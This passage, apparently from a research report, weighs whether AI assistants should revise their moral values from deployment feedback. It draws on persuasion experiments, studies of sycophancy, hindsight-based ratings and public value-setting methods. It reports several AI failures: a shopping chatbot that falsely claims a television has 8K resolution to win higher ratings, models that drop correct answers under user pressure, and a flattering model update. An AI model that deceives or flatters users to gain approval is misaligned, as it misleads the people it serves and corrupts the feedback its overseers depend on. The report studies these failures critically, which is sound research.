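*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives a reason to doubt that agreement makes people more certain. In this experiment, an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's political views, or talked about something else. Trying to weaken them lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that trying to strengthen them had any effect. The experiments on quarrels had no neutral condition, so they could not show whether agreement raised people's certainty or criticism lowered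 it. If quarrels follow the same pattern, an assistant that excuses the woman may not make her surer that she was right. It would only spare her the doubts that honest criticism would have raised. Her ratings would still be biased, but the bias would not grow with each conversation.

When a conversation changes someone's mind, part of the change can last long enough to affect later ratings. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of persuasive conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

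The best evidence against a powerful loop is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points.

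The invented example shows roughly how these figures would affect ratings if they stood in for the share of users influenced. Influencing 1% of users barely changes how strong an approval is as evidence, while influencing 21% lowers its likelihood ratio from 1.5 to 1.3. A slight slant in an assistant's everyday answers is therefore unlikely to corrupt its feedback much through persuasion alone, at least on questions like economic policy.

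Advice about a quarrel may influence people more than a covert slant does. Velez and colleagues point out that chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations, but the woman started hers and asked for a verdict. On the other hand, the covert chatbot argued against people's views, whereas an assistant that agrees with the woman has less room to change hers.

None of these experiments followed people for weeks while an assistant took their side in their own quarrels, or retrained an assistant on the ratings they gave afterwards. The sceptic's argument is therefore safer if it relies on the measured bias in users' first ratings rather than on a feedback loop that increases that bias.

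## The case that deployment can teach moral lessons

People learn much of their morality from experience, and a developer who fixes an assistant's values at release gives up the chance for it to do the same. Users' ratings are biased, but they are only a small part of what a company learns from running a product, so their bias doesn't defeat this argument.

### Experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should be free to try different ways of living, so that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". Lee (2003) quotes the passage in *Experiments in Living*, along with Mill's condition that the conduct injure nobody else. The beach day would not have met that condition, because it harmed the friend.

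*On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses a 1991 article in which the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson treats Mill's own life as the model experiment in living. Mill grew up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasures differ only in amount, fell into a depression at twenty, and recovered with the help of poetry. On Anderson's reading, his life tested a conception of the good. Schliesser is struck by how first-personal this test is, since Mill had to live with the result. An AI assistant doesn't live with the results of its advice, so it would have to learn from its users' experiments.

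Whole societies can also try out new norms. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging whether such a change was progress by looking at how it came about, which avoids assuming the answer. If people arrived at the new norm by reducing their biases or by experiments in living, that is a reason to think it is an improvement. A developer could apply the same test to an AI system's values without first knowing which values are right.

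Anderson's main example is the abolition of slavery, which she discusses in the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018). Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that enslaved people were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson thinks the escapes refuted this, because enslaved people continually fled north while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Enslaved people also broke tools, walked off plantations and wrote about what they had suffered, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. Anderson calls this kind of action contention. She thinks it is necessary because powerful people tend to assume that the rules they made suit everyone, and can ignore criticism that has no consequences for them.

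Escaping from slavery is far stronger evidence than returning to a chatbot, which takes almost no effort or risk. The people who fled were the ones slavery harmed, they took terrible risks, and free people did not flee into slavery. All of this would be very unlikely if slavery had been the better life, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

Anderson also describes how a thoughtful person can go wrong without such evidence. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet opposed slavery, but his plan for ending it would have made most people born into it wait decades for freedom, partly to protect slaveholders' fortunes. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately, a difference Anderson attributes to bias. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with new systems of labour after abolition. Freed people disputed the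 terms and won more freedom than many white abolitionists had argued for. She concludes that experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help to set them up and interpret the results.

This history may not generalise far. Wars and economic interests also helped to end slavery, and it is hard to separate resistance's effect on moral belief from that of argument. Anderson also assumes that moral principles are those everyone could accept together, which makes mass refusal unusually direct evidence. Animals can't organise, but many countries have laws to protect them, so resistance by the victims can't be the only way that moral beliefs improve. The case for learning from deployment depends only on her more modest point that people who design rules for others make mistakes which those others are well placed to notice.

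### How individuals learn

Railton's account in *Moral Learning* (2017) also covers victims who can't protest. He argues that people acquire moral understanding with the same general abilities they use to learn about causes and places. A rat exploring a maze forms a map that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. He thinks children form similar models of how people treat one another, which aren't centred on the child.

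To call this learning, Railton needs a standard of success that doesn't assume a particular moral theory. He suggests that moral judgements should be impartial, general, consistent and independent of authority, should guide thought and action, and should take account of harm and benefit to anyone affected. By age three or four, children treat hurting someone as worse than breaking a social rule. From about age six, some children refuse meat although their families eat it, and they cite animal suffering more than children from vegetarian families do. These children who refuse meat seem to have learned something that the people around them weren't teaching.

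Railton also polled his own students about self-driving cars. He asked whether a car should swerve into a wall, killing its rider, to avoid killing five pedestrians, and 38% said yes. At the next class he asked where they had imagined themselves, and 66% said in the car. After they saw that figure, he repeated the first question, and 57% said yes. A week later, 63% did. The classes had fewer than 40 students, there was no comparison group, and the new answer isn't necessarily the right one. Still, the students seem to have corrected for a personal stake they hadn't noticed, as a user rating advice about her own quarrel would need to do.

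Railton accepts that such learning is only as good as the sample of experience it draws on. A child who grows up in an unequal society tends to learn its prejudices. Railton thinks wider experience can undo them, and points to the rapid change in attitudes towards gay people. When more gay people came out, others realised that gay people were already part of their work and daily lives.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, agrees with much of this but adds that a learner needs a good trainer as well as good data, just as someone learning to fish needs an instructor who knows which fish are worth catching. Greene considers moral intuitions reasonably reliable about everyday give-and-take within a group, but less reliable in disputes between groups, where training may only reinforce each side's existing views.

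People develop their intuitions about everyday give-and-take, such as a quarrel over helping a friend move, by being on both sides of it. Sometimes they let others down and get blamed for it, and sometimes others let them down. An assistant that hears from the woman learns of her friend's anger only through the woman's account. This weakens the support that Greene's distinction might seem to give to learning from such quarrels.

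### What a fixed assistant would miss

Deployment falls well short of the conditions Anderson and Railton describe. Users don't help design the tests that companies run on them, the people harmed are mostly absent, and a company can ignore most complaints. But the people who choose an assistant's values before release are in a worse position in some ways. They are few, and probably as unrepresentative of humanity as the philosophers Anderson criticises in the interview for the Prindle Institute for Ethics. They also have to rely heavily on what she calls simulated deliberation, imagining a case and consulting one's reaction to it. She points out that people often regret real decisions they considered carefully, and thinks imagined decisions deserve even less trust.

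An assistant with over a billion users will face situations that nobody at the company imagined. Suppose its designers, who mostly get on with their parents, gave it a strong preference for reconciling families. Adults who had cut off an abusive parent would repeatedly tell it that its advice was hurting them. A million human advisers would at least make different mistakes, but every copy of the assistant would make the same one as long as its values stayed fixed. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* adds that moral learning will matter more as AI systems become more autonomous.

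This is a strong argument for being willing to revise an assistant's values, but a weaker one for letting feedback revise them automatically, because a developer can also keep a released model's values fixed, study what users report, and change the next version. Evidence too weak to justify changing a value can still justify an investigation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the preference for reconciliation is a mistake, then sees a pattern of complaints that is four times as likely if the preference is a mistake as if it isn't. The odds of a mistake rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. That would be a poor reason to retrain the model at once, but ignoring it would be reckless when the advice reaches millions of families.

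### What each kind of information can show

The earlier distinction between facts, the application of a value and the value itself helps to sort what a company can learn from use.

| What deployment yields | Facts | How a value applies | The value itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Good evidence of whether the user liked the answer | Weak, because a click doesn't identify the fault | Very weak, and sometimes misleading when the user has a stake |
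| Stated reasons | Good where the user was in a position to know | Often strong, since users can explain their circumstances | Sometimes strong, if the argument survives scrutiny |
| Complaints from people affected | Good on what the advice did to them | Strong on whose interests it overlooked | Often the best available, though they have a stake too |
| Observed consequences | Strong if there is a fair comparison | Strong on whether the assistant achieves what it aims at | Indirect, because someone must decide which consequences matter |
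| New kinds of case | Show what people use the assistant for | Show where its principles give no clear answer | Can reveal a conflict between values without settling it |

Other people can assess a stated reason without trusting whoever gave it, which is a great advantage over a rating. The woman might say her friend had found another helper the night before. If true, that would matter a good deal, however much she wants to be excused. But people choose which reasons to mention. A million users could give true excuses and leave out most of the facts that count against them, so a model that weighed each reason perfectly could still end up too lenient.

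The reasons users give can also explain behaviour that usage figures only record. *Like a Therapist, But Not* (2026) analysed Reddit users' accounts of turning to AI for emotional support. It found that demonstrable results, trust and response quality influenced continued use more than emotional bonding alone. People may be wrong about their own motives, but a count of return visits could not have suggested this explanation.

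Consequences often become visible only when someone combines conversation logs with other data. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) matched people's chat histories with their scores on a depression questionnaire. People with more symptoms confided more and sought more support, but ChatGPT was not reliably more likely to direct them to professional help. A developer that already wants its assistant to look after vulnerable users could learn that the assistant may be applying that value badly. The study doesn't establish that more referrals would have helped, and it gives no reason to care more or less about vulnerable people.

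Complaints from people harmed by an assistant's advice come closest to the contention that Anderson describes. The woman's friend also has a stake in the quarrel, so she isn't impartial, but she can supply what the woman left out. She might also make an argument about the value itself, for instance that an assistant that excuses people because they're tired always puts the burden on whoever isn't there to object. A developer could test that argument against cases that don't involve the friend. But people in her position rarely learn that an assistant was involved.

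### What Reddit posts revealed about attachment to ChatGPT

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) give the best example of deployment revealing something a company needed to know in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. They collected 137,154 posts made on the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025, and used software to find recurring topics. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about feelings of attachment or companionship rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began to climb soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024.

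The researchers then tested whether anyone could have noticed at the time. Their monitoring method processes posts in date order and raises an alert when a topic has clearly become more common. They limited the chance of a false alarm among the tracked topics to 10%. The earliest alert about therapy came on October 29, 2024, about six months before public criticism made OpenAI withdraw an update that had made the model flatter users.

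Dai and colleagues say this was also months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the effect. That is true of the effect's scale, but OpenAI had already mentioned the risk of emotional reliance in an August 2024 document about GPT-4o. The posts added evidence that emotional use was growing among real users, which pre-release testing could not have provided.

The complaints also showed that emotional engagement mattered to people much more than its share of messages would indicate. In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, at least 30.5% of the complaints about the new model involved emotional engagement, although OpenAI's researchers had classified only about 2% of messages under relationships and personal reflection.

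The forum's users are not typical. Reddit's population is disproportionately young, male, white and educated, and people post only what they think is worth posting. Dai and colleagues also do not formally claim that GPT-4o caused the rise. The alert depended on human judgement too. Categories learned from the first 16 weeks of posts were too crude to trigger one. With later categories, posts expressing gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time as posts about therapy, but it isn't obvious that anyone would have thought gratitude worth investigating.

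The alert also did not show whether the trend was bad. Of the posts about therapy but not companionship, 20% included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. The data revealed a new kind of case and something about how common it was. To decide whether an assistant should encourage such attachment, OpenAI would also have needed evidence about how these users fared later and a view of what a good life with other people involves.

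### The cost of distrusting users

A developer worried about sycophancy might train an assistant to keep its answers when users object. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what other effects this training has. They gave four small open models questions about facts and mathematics. After each answer, either the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether the model was sure, or the model received a reference note supporting the correct answer. A good model would ignore the user's suggestion but learn from the note.

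Before any extra training, the four models abandoned correct answers under pressure 17% to 74% of the time, averaged over four datasets. They corrected wrong answers 54% to 64% of the time after reading a note, but only 40% to 56% of the time when the same note appeared as the user's own opinion. So the models already underweighted evidence from users, even though most of them gave in easily to users who offered no evidence.

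Training models to resist pressure often made them worse at using evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, it made Llama-3.1-8B give in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but also made it 53.7 points less likely to correct itself after reading a note. Training the same model to use evidence on mathematics problems made it do so 15.0 points more often, but it also gave in to pressure 11.7 points more often. Training for both helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two abilities still did not improve together.

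Ma and colleagues found a possible explanation inside the models. On one dataset, they identified the 50 neurons most involved in giving way to pressure and the 50 most involved in using evidence. The two sets shared between 32 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. A method that suppresses one behaviour may therefore easily suppress the other.

Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on questions about obscure facts improved both its resistance to pressure and its use of evidence, so the trade-off between them isn't inevitable. But all four models were small, and none of the questions were moral. The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored very well on using evidence. The experiment also measured changes in answers within a conversation, whereas permanently changing a model's values would require retraining.

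The danger probably extends to moral advice. Suppose the woman's friend asks an assistant about the quarrel, and it tells her not to make a fuss about a cancelled favour. She replies that the movers cost her a week's rent and that the illness was made up. If the assistant has learned to treat objections as pressure, it may politely repeat itself. Such training would give a developer some of the immunity to criticism that Anderson thinks powerful people must lose before they learn anything.

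### Could a capable model learn only the reasons?

The most optimistic reply to the sceptic is that better models will recognise when feedback is biased. A capable model can already work out that a user liked an answer because it excused her behaviour. Perhaps it could disregard her relief, keep any good argument she made, and improve its values with every conversation.

Recognising the bias isn't enough, because a model rewarded for approval can use what it knows about users to please them, as a model trained by Williams and colleagues did. A more capable model would understand its users better, and if it were still rewarded for their approval, it would also be better at winning it.

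For a model to learn only the reasons, its reward would have to depend on them. A sound argument would have to count in favour of a change even if the message was furious, and a grateful message with no argument would have to count for nothing. The training data would need many examples in which the user's mood didn't match the quality of the argument. Someone like Greene's good trainer would also have to mark which arguments were sound, because users' approval can't show that.

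The model would also need arguments from people on every side, since even a perfect judge can't weigh an argument that nobody has given it. It would also have to become more responsive to arguments without becoming more responsive to insistence, which Ma and colleagues found difficult in small models. Larger models may distinguish the two better, but the study did not include any.

Even a model that met these requirements would need checking. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers can't rely on their moral intuitions merely because sophisticated learning produced them, and must give reasons to trust them. A developer would have to give the same kind of reasons to trust an AI system's revised values, such as their agreement with the judgments of informed people who had no stake in the cases.

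A safer way to use a capable model would be to let it read feedback without rewarding it for pleasing anyone. Historians can learn much from slaveholders' defences of slavery without adopting their views, partly because nobody rewards them for agreeing. Similarly, a model with fixed values could read a million conversations and list the arguments, harms and unfamiliar cases that its designers had overlooked. People could then investigate the list and decide what to change in the next version. The model's existing values would still influence what it noticed, so if it gave too little weight to people outside the conversation, it might omit the friend's complaint.

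## Better ways to gather moral evidence from people

Users who rate advice about their own conduct judge it early, alone and with a stake in the answer. Developers can consult people in ways that avoid some of these problems, but each method avoids different ones and costs far more per opinion than collecting a click.

### Raters with no stake

The most direct remedy for self-interest is to have people outside the quarrel rate the assistant's replies. A stranger who reads about the beach day gains nothing from a reply that excuses it. Community Alignment's paid annotators showed no clear preference for replies that agreed with invalid moral claims, and Shapira and colleagues expect reward models to be less sycophantic when the raters didn't write the prompts.

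The stranger still has only the woman's account, and a company can't ask her friend for a second one without revealing the lie. But it could recruit pairs of people who have quarrelled, ask both to describe what happened, and have strangers read both accounts before judging a reply. That would meet more of Rawls's conditions than a rating button does, and a large developer could probably afford a few hundred such cases.

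Strangers' verdicts may be more useful for testing a model than for training it. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared ways of making small models less sycophantic and report that methods with access to the human labels during training did not solve the problem. Perhaps a model trained on labels of who was in the wrong learns too little about why.

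### Ratings after the consequences are known

People usually know more about advice once they have seen how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, based a training method on this. Their chatbots advised users on shopping, restaurants and online courses, and the users had to rely on the chatbots for information about the options.

An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying the cheapest suitable set is worth 1 to her, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. The chatbot falsely says that a set has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure that the claim is true. She therefore expects the purchase to be worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$, but its real value is −1. Because lying can raise the expected value without raising the real value, Liang and colleagues collect the rating after the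 evaluator has seen the outcome.

Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and could expose people to harm, so a larger language model played the customer during training. It simulated the result of each purchase, then chose the better of two conversations. When small models were trained on immediate ratings instead, their simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of shopping chatbot on 200 people. Each person had to find an item with a required feature, and rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether their item had the feature. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchase. The benefit score below runs from −1 for an unsuitable item to 1 for the cheapest suitable item, with 0 for buying nothing.

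| Model trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating (out of 5) | Benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Both advisers received almost the same first ratings, so a company comparing them on those ratings would have had no reason to choose the honest one. Among people who used the model trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

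Moral advice is harder to treat this way. The researchers could define a good purchase in advance, but there is no similar definition of how the woman should have treated her friend. Her later rating would also still be her own judgment. If her friend never finds out about the beach, she may look back on the chatbot's excuse as excellent advice, and training on such ratings would favour lies that nobody discovers.

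The adviser can't gain by misleading a simulator that never receives its replies, but the simulated consequences may rest on mistaken assumptions. If the simulation has friends forgiving quickly, excuses will look harmless. Hindsight would be more useful for moral questions if a stranger did the rating after seeing what really happened to both women.

### Panels that represent more people

A panel can correct for the skewed sample of people who leave ratings. In the earlier example, a million self-selected ratings overstated approval by 25 percentage points. A random sample of 500 users would have a margin of error of about 4 points if nearly everyone invited took part.

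Anthropic tried consulting the public in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, a model uses a short list of written principles to compare answers, and those comparisons train the assistant. In the collective version, members of the public submitted principles and voted on one another's (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*). The voting platform favoured statements that drew support from groups that otherwise disagreed, a method called bridging.

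Bridging can protect a minority that a simple vote would ignore. Suppose 80% of participants belong to one group and 20% to another. One statement has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or 74% of all participants. Another has 65% support in both groups. The first statement would win a simple vote, but the second would win under bridging. This might help people with invisible illnesses, whose objections to feigned sickness would otherwise be outvoted.

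However, statements that attract broad support can be too vague to use. Klingefjord and colleagues list some that the process produced, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". They were promoting a rival method and may have chosen weak examples, but an assistant couldn't use either statement to decide what to say to the woman. Another, that the AI should not give advice, is clear enough to apply to her case, but an assistant that followed it would refuse to discuss her situation.

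A panel that met and questioned witnesses could be more specific, since it could hear from the two women and from people with chronic illnesses. It would also need someone to speak for animals or future people when a question affected them. But the organisers would choose the witnesses and write the question. People would probably answer "May an exhausted person cancel a favour?" differently from "May someone lie to a friend and leave her to pay for movers?" A developer could check for this kind of influence by giving two panels different briefings on the same issue. If their verdicts differed, the briefings had probably influenced them. Even matching verdicts would show only what informed members of a population think, and a whole population can be wrong.

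### The values behind a choice

Votes, like clicks, don't show the reasons behind people's opinions. Klingefjord and colleagues propose an alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, that is designed to find those reasons. A language model interviews each participant about a question that a user might ask an assistant, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. If the participant answers with a slogan, the model asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they focused on at the time.

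The interviewer then writes a "values card", which lists things the participant considers worth attending to for their own sake. For someone who might have said only "pro-choice", the card might describe encouraging the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Participants next judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context. One value is wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what mattered in the other or balances it against something else. For the beach day, participants might judge that "help a tired person rest" is less wise than "help her rest without burdening someone else". These judgements form the moral graph, in which links lead from each value to wiser ones.

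The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. These figures suggest that people might accept this method for settling the values of a product they share. They are weak evidence that the winning values are right, because they are approval ratings too.

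A better sign is that values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top although nobody had named these people as experts. Anderson's history of abolition suggests that such people notice things others miss, so a method that finds them without choosing them in advance has an advantage over both clicks and a simple vote.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values are hard to fake in this format, because people know what to attend to only if they have acted on the value. But a person can be sincere and still leave things out. The woman might describe a value of respecting her own limits, and her card might list many things to notice about tiredness but nothing about her friend. The interviewer also chooses the words on the card and could make an ordinary excuse sound wise. The researchers accept that the method is poorly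 suited to conflicts that are really about who has power over whom. They also left training a model on the graph to future work.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper that builds on the moral graph, proposes that formal theories of values and norms could guide the reasoning that models write before they answer, so that training would not depend on the final answer alone. *Accounting for Context* (2026) contrasts values learned by passively observing users with values shaped by reasons and argument, and its researchers plan to add dialogues in which people and AI systems exchange arguments. Dialogue gives other people a chance to object. For example, anyone who had waited for help on moving day might have objected that the woman's card left out the friend.

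### Simulating the people affected

Interviews and panels take people's time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid this by having a model imagine the people affected by a piece of advice. When a user describes a quarrel, the model lists those people and keeps the three most relevant. It then writes ten replies, some of them from other people's points of view. A frozen copy of the model judges whether each reply endorses the user's conduct or pushes back, and whether each person, including the user, would find that stance acceptable. Training teaches the model to prefer replies that everyone accepts over replies that anyone rejects, so a majority can't outvote any one person.

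Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained models from four families this way. The table gives average results, and the ideal figure in every row is zero.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General advice: gap between the model's and humans' rates of endorsing the user | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Stated plans to do harm: share endorsed | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Quarrels where Reddit blamed the poster: share of posters cleared | 75.0% | 34.1% |
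| The same quarrel told from each side: share where both tellers are cleared | 62.9% | 26.6% |

These improvements are large, but the main model tested also condemned more of the posters whom Reddit had cleared. When it received both sides of a quarrel, it blamed both people about as often as it excused both, so that test showed no clear lean towards criticism. Training a model to stay neutral worked less well. When a user admitted to cheating on his girlfriend, the neutral model told him his feelings were valid and did not discuss the cheating.

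The method needs no human verdicts as training labels, but it still relies on people outside the quarrels to set the standard for how lenient to be. The researchers adjusted its prompts and settings until the model endorsed users about as often as human advisers did on a separate set of questions.

A simulated friend is also based only on what the woman has written, so it can't complain about the cost of the movers if she leaves that out. The researchers also warn that simulated people may reflect a model's stereotypes. And if everyone affected gets a veto, a simulated abusive parent might veto any reply that supports an adult child's decision to break off contact. The assistant could then learn to push for reconciliation, which is the mistake that users' complaints might have corrected. The grading rubrics in which Claude defined appealing values as agreement had a similar weakness.

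### How developers revise values now

Anthropic and OpenAI write and edit the public documents that set out the values they want their models to have. Users can supply context but can't change the norms in these documents. Because Claude's values may be flawed, Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical judgements.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining subject to human oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the limits. Outside developers and users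 direct the model within those limits, and memories of past conversations help it understand what a user intends or prefers.

In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new Spec also counts it as a failure if a model "optimizes for immediate approval" or privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how users might respond to consequences they have overlooked, mention those consequences when appropriate, and let users decide. For example, it could ask the woman how her friend had managed the move. It should treat instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec, in much the same way. According to Mowshowitz, it should report its disagreements but has no authority to rewrite the text.

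People at OpenAI have that authority. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company regularly revises the document in response to public feedback and problems found in use. It doesn't expect smarter models to make the document unnecessary, because intelligence alone doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another, and people need a text they can dispute.

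The editors are not ideal judges either, by the standards this report has applied to users. One of the goals in the Spec's preamble is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", and legal and communications staff take part in the discussions. OpenAI has committed to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but it decides which time is beneficial. Dozens of people have contributed text to a document that affects more than a billion users. The company was pleasantly surprised by how often the contributors reached consensus, which may reflect careful argument or how much colleagues at one firm have in common.

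The great advantage of a written document is that outsiders can see when it changes. Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions of OpenAI's document and found that the sections on loving humanity and being curious had been cut back. OpenAI described the cuts as removing style guidance, and he objected that loving humanity is not a style. Whoever is right, outsiders could criticize the change within days. If training on clicks had made a model slightly less caring, they would have had no change in the text to find.

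Even a good specification doesn't guarantee a good model. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own specifications and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that a developer's tests may miss how people use a model in practice, for instance in extremely long chats, and that monitoring after release could help. OpenAI says that when training accidentally teaches behaviour that conflicts with its Model Spec, it changes either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the accident reveals a bad rule, but it could also turn drift caused by users' ratings into official policy. Such a revision therefore needs reasons other than the model's new behaviour.

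### Comparing the evidence

The table compares these sources of evidence on moral questions. The judgements are rough, and a badly run panel could easily be worse evidence than a thoughtful complaint.

| Source | Impartiality | Information | Coverage | Openness to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment feedback | Poor when users rate advice about themselves | Rich in detail, but usually from one side | Very wide range of situations; absent people missing | Poor if it retrains the model automatically |
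| Independent raters | Good | Good if they read both accounts | Limited by cost | Good, since others can judge the same cases |
| Ratings with hindsight | Poor if the user is still the rater | Better on visible consequences | Only where someone can observe or simulate the outcome | Good on predictions, weaker on values |
| Representative panels | Fairly good, but organisers can frame the issue | Depends on the briefing and witnesses | Good for the chosen population, on few questions | Good if the briefing and any dissent are public |
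| Moral graph | Mixed, since people describe their own values | Includes reasons and personal experience | A few contexts so far | Good, since people can inspect each link |
| Simulated stakeholders | Better than the user alone, but with the model's biases | Only what the user wrote, plus guesses | Wide and cheap | Limited if the same model checks its own work |
| Developers' documents | Weakened by commercial interests | Strong on the technology, weaker on users' lives | Any topic, but few authors | Good when changes are public |

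Deployment feedback is best at finding situations that nobody anticipated and worst at judging them fairly. The slower methods have roughly the opposite strengths, so a developer can use feedback to choose which questions to examine and then use those methods to answer them.

### Who asks and who decides

In the earlier example, complaints raised from 10% to 31% the probability that the assistant's preference for reconciling families was too strong, which is enough to open an inquiry. With users' permission, the developer could then draw a random sample of conversations in which the assistant had urged reconciliation, including many whose users never complained. It could ask those users what happened afterwards, recruit parents and adult children to describe estrangements from both sides, and have people with no stake judge the advice.

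Suppose the results of this inquiry are six times as likely if the preference is a mistake as if it is sound. The odds that it is a mistake rise from 4:9 to 24:9, a probability of about 73%. If the results are instead three times as likely if the preference is sound, the probability falls to about 13%, and the developer has good reason to keep the preference despite the complaints. The calculation assumes that the inquiry brings new evidence. If a panel read only the original complaints, the calculation would partly count them twice.

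The people who decide should not be responsible for meeting usage targets. At OpenAI, the "Code Orange" over GPT-4o's less popular successor showed how strongly such targets can count against a safer model. If the people deciding change the preference, they can publish the new wording with their reasons and any dissent. The developer then has to train the model and test it on new cases, checking that it treats both sides of a quarrel consistently and hasn't started to condemn people who did nothing wrong. New complaints can be a reason to reconsider the decision, but a fall in ratings alone shouldn't reverse it.

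Most updates would not need any of this, because they concern facts or a user's circumstances and don't change the assistant's values. Emergencies need a faster process. OpenAI was right to withdraw its flattering update within days without convening a panel. But users also demanded GPT-4o back when a safer model replaced it, so the number of complaints can't determine what counts as an emergency. A developer could reserve quick reversals for complaints that describe a specific harm someone other than the user can check.
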